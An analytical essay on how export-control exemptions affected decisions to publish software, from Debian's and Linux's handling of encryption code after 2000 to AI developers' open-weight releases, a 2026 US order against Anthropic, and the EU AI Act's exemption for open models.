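Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of programs, called packages. Because of US export controls, it kept encryption packages in a "non-US" archive on a server abroad. In March 2001 a Debian developer, greg (2001), counted 183 packages there. The split also affected programs in the main archive. For example, greg expected that merging the two archives would let fetchmail, a program for collecting email, support SSL encryption.

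Debian could have notified BXA and merged the archives in early 2000, but it waited until March 2002. Towns (2002), in *Cryptographic software in main archive*, called the new rules a "twisty morass" and wrote that Debian had been more reluctant to go ahead than some other free software groups. Debian wanted a lawyer's opinion first, and Hewlett-Packard helped it find one.

*Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive* (Thomsen, 2001) contains both Debian's questions and the lawyer's answers. Debian wanted the merger because it would allow a single set of CDs and reduce the work for volunteers, and because it thought an operating system without well-integrated encryption was unlikely to be competitive. It also worried that the government might tighten the rules again, and asked whether it would then have to destroy its copies. Thomsen could not predict that, but pointed out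 that the rules had been getting looser for a decade.

Thomsen advised that Debian needed one notice for the existing archive and another whenever it added a new encryption program. Debian had to send each notice by the time it made the program public, so it rebuilt its upload system to let only the archive's managers read a new package until the system had emailed BXA. The system also printed paper copies, which volunteers mailed once a week. BXA's estimate of five minutes per notice was probably about right for the notice itself, but it didn't include the months Debian spent preparing to send notices.

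Thomsen also warned that anyone who sold a product containing the compiled programs would face the rules for commercial software, including a technical review. A company selling Debian's encryption programs on CDs might therefore need a BXA review first, even though a student could download the same programs freely.

Apache, the leading web server, moved faster. Its SSL module, mod_ssl, had been a separate add-on. According to mod_ssl's *ssl faq*, it was included in Apache 2 in 2001, after the government had relaxed the export rules.

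The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, did not include encryption until late 2002. Developers had long maintained a separate "international" patch that let the kernel encrypt disks. *Strong Cryptography in the Linux Kernel* (Cooke and Bryson, 2003) explains that the patch had to stay separate because the main kernel's website was in the United States. Kernel developer Garzik wrote in *crypto* (February 2002) that distributing encryption had been "OK for a while now" and that he would love to see it in the kernel.

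Distrust of American contributors remained a problem. FreeS/WAN, a project based outside the United States, had written IPsec, a system for encrypting network traffic, for Linux. In May 2002, Miller (2002) complained in *Re* that its developers would not let him or any other US citizen edit the code if it joined the main kernel. He found this unacceptable because he maintained the kernel's networking code. Before 2000, American code could bring foreign encryption software under US controls, as Hecker (2000) explains in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, so the policy had made sense then. FreeS/WAN was still guarding against that risk more than two years after BXA relaxed the rules.

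Linus Torvalds merged a new encryption system and a different version of IPsec into the development kernel in October 2002. In *Crypto and IPSec Merged into 2.5*, Corbet called the merged code the first serious cryptographic code in the mainline kernel. The export rule made the merge possible, but Cooke and Bryson give technical reasons for its timing. The developers wanted to stop maintaining duplicate code and to fully support IPv6, a new version of the internet's basic protocol whose specification included packet encryption.

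Debian, Apache and Linux were already open source before January 2000 and had no closed products to release. They responded to the exemption by adding encryption or moving encryption code from abroad to the United States.

### Companies that sold encryption

Companies with closed products had more reason to change their practices. eWeek's *Crypto Headache* (2001) reported that a review typically took at least a month, and more often three or four, and that legal fees were often $10,000 per product. Perry Metzger, who ran the open source company Wasabi Systems, said his firm simply wrote the encryption it needed, sent the Commerce Department a standard notice and shipped the product.

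These costs are higher than BXA's 30-day timetable suggests. For the program that would earn 100 a year closed, half of it from abroad, and 60 open, a four-month review would cost about 17 if the maker applied only once the program was ready to sell, still well below the 40 that publishing would cost. But a programmer who expected to make $2,000 from foreign sales could not have justified $10,000 in legal fees, so she could either give the program away or not export it.

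The exemption could also have helped open source without persuading any company to switch to it. Wasabi could ship a new product while a closed-source rival waited for approval, and over several years firms like Wasabi might have won more customers. That would have increased the share of encryption software that was open.

Network Associates owned PGP, the best-known program for encrypting email. It had published the complete source code of earlier versions so that outsiders could check for back doors, meaning hidden ways to read users' messages. New managers took over in late 2000 and decided to publish less of the code, according to *Zimmermann leaves Network Associates* (Zimmermann, 2001), an account by PGP's inventor. The exemption gave them little reason to keep publishing all of it, because the company sold the compiled program, which BXA reviewed as a commercial product whether or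 not the source code was public.

An earlier exemption had influenced PGP much more directly. Printed source code was outside the EAR, so in 1997 PGP's makers published theirs in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to produce a version for use abroad. Printing thousands of pages of code was an inconvenient way to distribute a program, and they did it because of the exemption. But they already wanted foreigners to have PGP, so the exemption mainly determined the form in which they published it.

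In none of these cases did a company make a profitable program public to avoid export review. A small developer may have done so, but probably would not have announced the reason. The larger organizations had other, well-documented reasons for publishing.

### Reasons for opening and closing AI models

BIS never enforced the control on model weights, so no developer had to choose between getting a license and publishing. We therefore can't directly test whether the exemption encouraged developers to publish. The reasons developers gave for later releases are weaker evidence, especially since a company that published to avoid regulation might not want to admit it.

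When OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said they would help smaller organizations and poorer countries that could not afford closed models, and would spread AI built in the United States on democratic values. It continued to sell access to its best models.

Avoiding 4E091 could not have been much of a motive for publishing the weights, even if OpenAI had expected the control to return. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of 4E091's threshold. The entry would not have required a license to export the weights even if OpenAI had kept the model closed.

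Meta moved in the other direction, from open models toward closed ones. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could publish its models because it did not make its money by selling access to them, and that openness would keep it from depending on a competitor's platform. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta then released its first Muse Spark models as closed models. By December 2026 it also had Muse Spark Open, which Amazon included in a comparison of open-weight models. Zuckerberg's explanations concerned Meta's business and safety, which an exemption from export licensing would have affected little.

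Chinese laboratories, which don't need the American exemption, have published most of the best open models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that openness helped attract talent and that a closed model would give only a temporary advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, suggest that US export controls on chips also contributed by pushing Chinese companies to develop cheaper, open technology.

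This is plausible, although Liang's reasons would apply even if chips were plentiful. A company that is short of chips cannot run its model for millions of foreign customers, so it loses less by letting them run it themselves. For such a company, chip controls make a closed model less valuable, whether or not the government exempts published weights.

The most recent large American release came on December 1, 2026, when Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo. Amazon (2026) explained that customers wanted control over their AI, including the ability to run a model on their own machines and adapt it with their own data. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) presents the release, along with new Amazon chips and computers, as part of a race to offer businesses much cheaper AI. Amazon can profit from a free model if customers pay to run it on that hardware.

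BIS had deleted 4E091 twelve days earlier, so there was no license requirement under that entry for Amazon to avoid. Ergo also fits Habibi's finding that developers are more willing to publish models that are not far ahead of existing open ones. On Amazon's own test of real software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, compared with 58.6 for the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8. Amazon would have had trouble charging as much for access to Ergo as Anthropic and OpenAI charged for those models.

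### After the June 2026 order

The June 12 letter to Anthropic burdened a closed model much more than 4E091 would have, because it led to a complete shutdown. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets people use, change and redistribute a model with almost no conditions. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai marketed it on "borderless access", since any company could download the model and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

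Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to American policy rather than a coincidence. That is reasonable for the marketing, which Z.ai could have written overnight. But training and testing a leading model takes much longer, so GLM-5.2 was almost certainly finished, or nearly so, before Lutnick sent his letter. Z.ai had also been publishing its GLM models under the same license since 2025. The order probably changed, at most, the release date and the marketing.

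A third example comes from Japan, where Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This is the most explicit reference to export rules in these announcements. However, the claim depends on Sakana being outside the United States, and a foreign company can make it about a closed model too.

A bank that used Fable 5 through Anthropic's service lost access on June 12, while one running downloaded weights on its own computers could keep working whatever the US government ordered. Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own future.

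The order's effect on demand is harder to determine. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61 percent of usage among the top models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The second figure covers only the top models, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Their article appeared less than three weeks after the order, so most of the growth must have happened before the order.

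Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year and that people had built more than 200,000 models from Qwen. It acknowledges that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue.

More demand for open models would not necessarily lead an American company to publish one. A customer who leaves Anthropic for GLM-5.2 helps Z.ai, which had already published its model. An American company that published its model might win some of these customers, but it would compete for them with every other open model, and many would pay it nothing. It would also lose the customers still paying for its closed model.

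The companies under the most pressure kept their best models closed. Anthropic negotiated with the government and restored access without publishing the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, yet OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was also closed. This fits the expectation that a company with a profitable closed model will wait out a short ban, but because the restrictions on Anthropic ended within three weeks, it is weak evidence of what either company would do under a lasting one.

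### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act provides another test, since it exempts some open models from duties that closed ones must meet. The Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- prepare technical documentation for regulators;
- give documentation to companies that build products with the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
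- publish a summary of the material used in training.

Developers of open models can skip the two kinds of documentation, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

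The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must also assess the models' risks, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training operations are estimated as 6 × weights × tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25, so publishing its weights would not earn the exemption.

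This is almost the opposite of the American approach. A model trained with 10^26 operations, the level at which ECCN 4E091 began, would be at ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, and its developer would face the same duties in Europe whether or not it published the weights. The European exemption therefore gives developers of the most powerful models no reason to publish them. For smaller models it saves some paperwork, which is unlikely to make up for losing a profitable closed business.

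The European exemption also has a stricter test of openness than the EAR. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, or that impose extra terms on companies above a certain number of users. Llama 4's license fails this test because of its clause on very large companies, even though BIS probably regarded weights released on such terms as published. Meta could have removed the clause to qualify its smaller models for the exemption, but it kept the clause when it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

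The French company Mistral lobbied for lighter treatment of models like its own while governments were negotiating the Act. In February 2024, soon after they reached a deal, it launched its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a closed product. It later returned to publishing large models, and Amazon's comparison lists Mistral Large 4 among those with open weights. The exemption could have contributed to the decision to publish that model only if it fell below the systemic-risk threshold.

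Developers also have a reason to call a model open without meeting the Act's conditions. In 2024 the researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse assessed more than 45 AI systems that their makers called open, using 14 measures such as license terms, documentation and access to training data. They found that many were "open weight" at best, and that many developers avoided scrutiny by withholding information about their training data. They warned regulators against treating a model as open because of its license alone.

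Their survey came before the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the developers they studied were not yet avoiding paperwork by claiming to be open. Many probably wanted open source's good reputation and help from outside programmers. The Act added a legal benefit to a label that companies were already using loosely. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026.
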